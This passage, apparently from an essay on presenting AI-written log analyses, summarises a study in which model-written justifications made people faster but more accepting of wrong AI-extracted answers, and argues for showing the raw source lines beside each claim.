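The same review cites findings that people often ignore links to external pages but engage more with evidence inside the answer, for example in a dropdown. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of support for people judging whether details that an AI had extracted from science articles were correct. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of why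 the answer was appropriate.

People worked faster with the passages than with the full article and were about as accurate. They were also faster with the explanations, but accepted more of the wrong answers. The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might mislead people less. But a log report usually contains the same kind of text, a fluent argument for its own conclusion. Printing the raw lines beside each claim should help readers more than further explanation of why the claim is right. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full source may give better accuracy for complicated answers, so readers of a root cause analysis also need a quick way to open the log at the quoted line and scroll from there.
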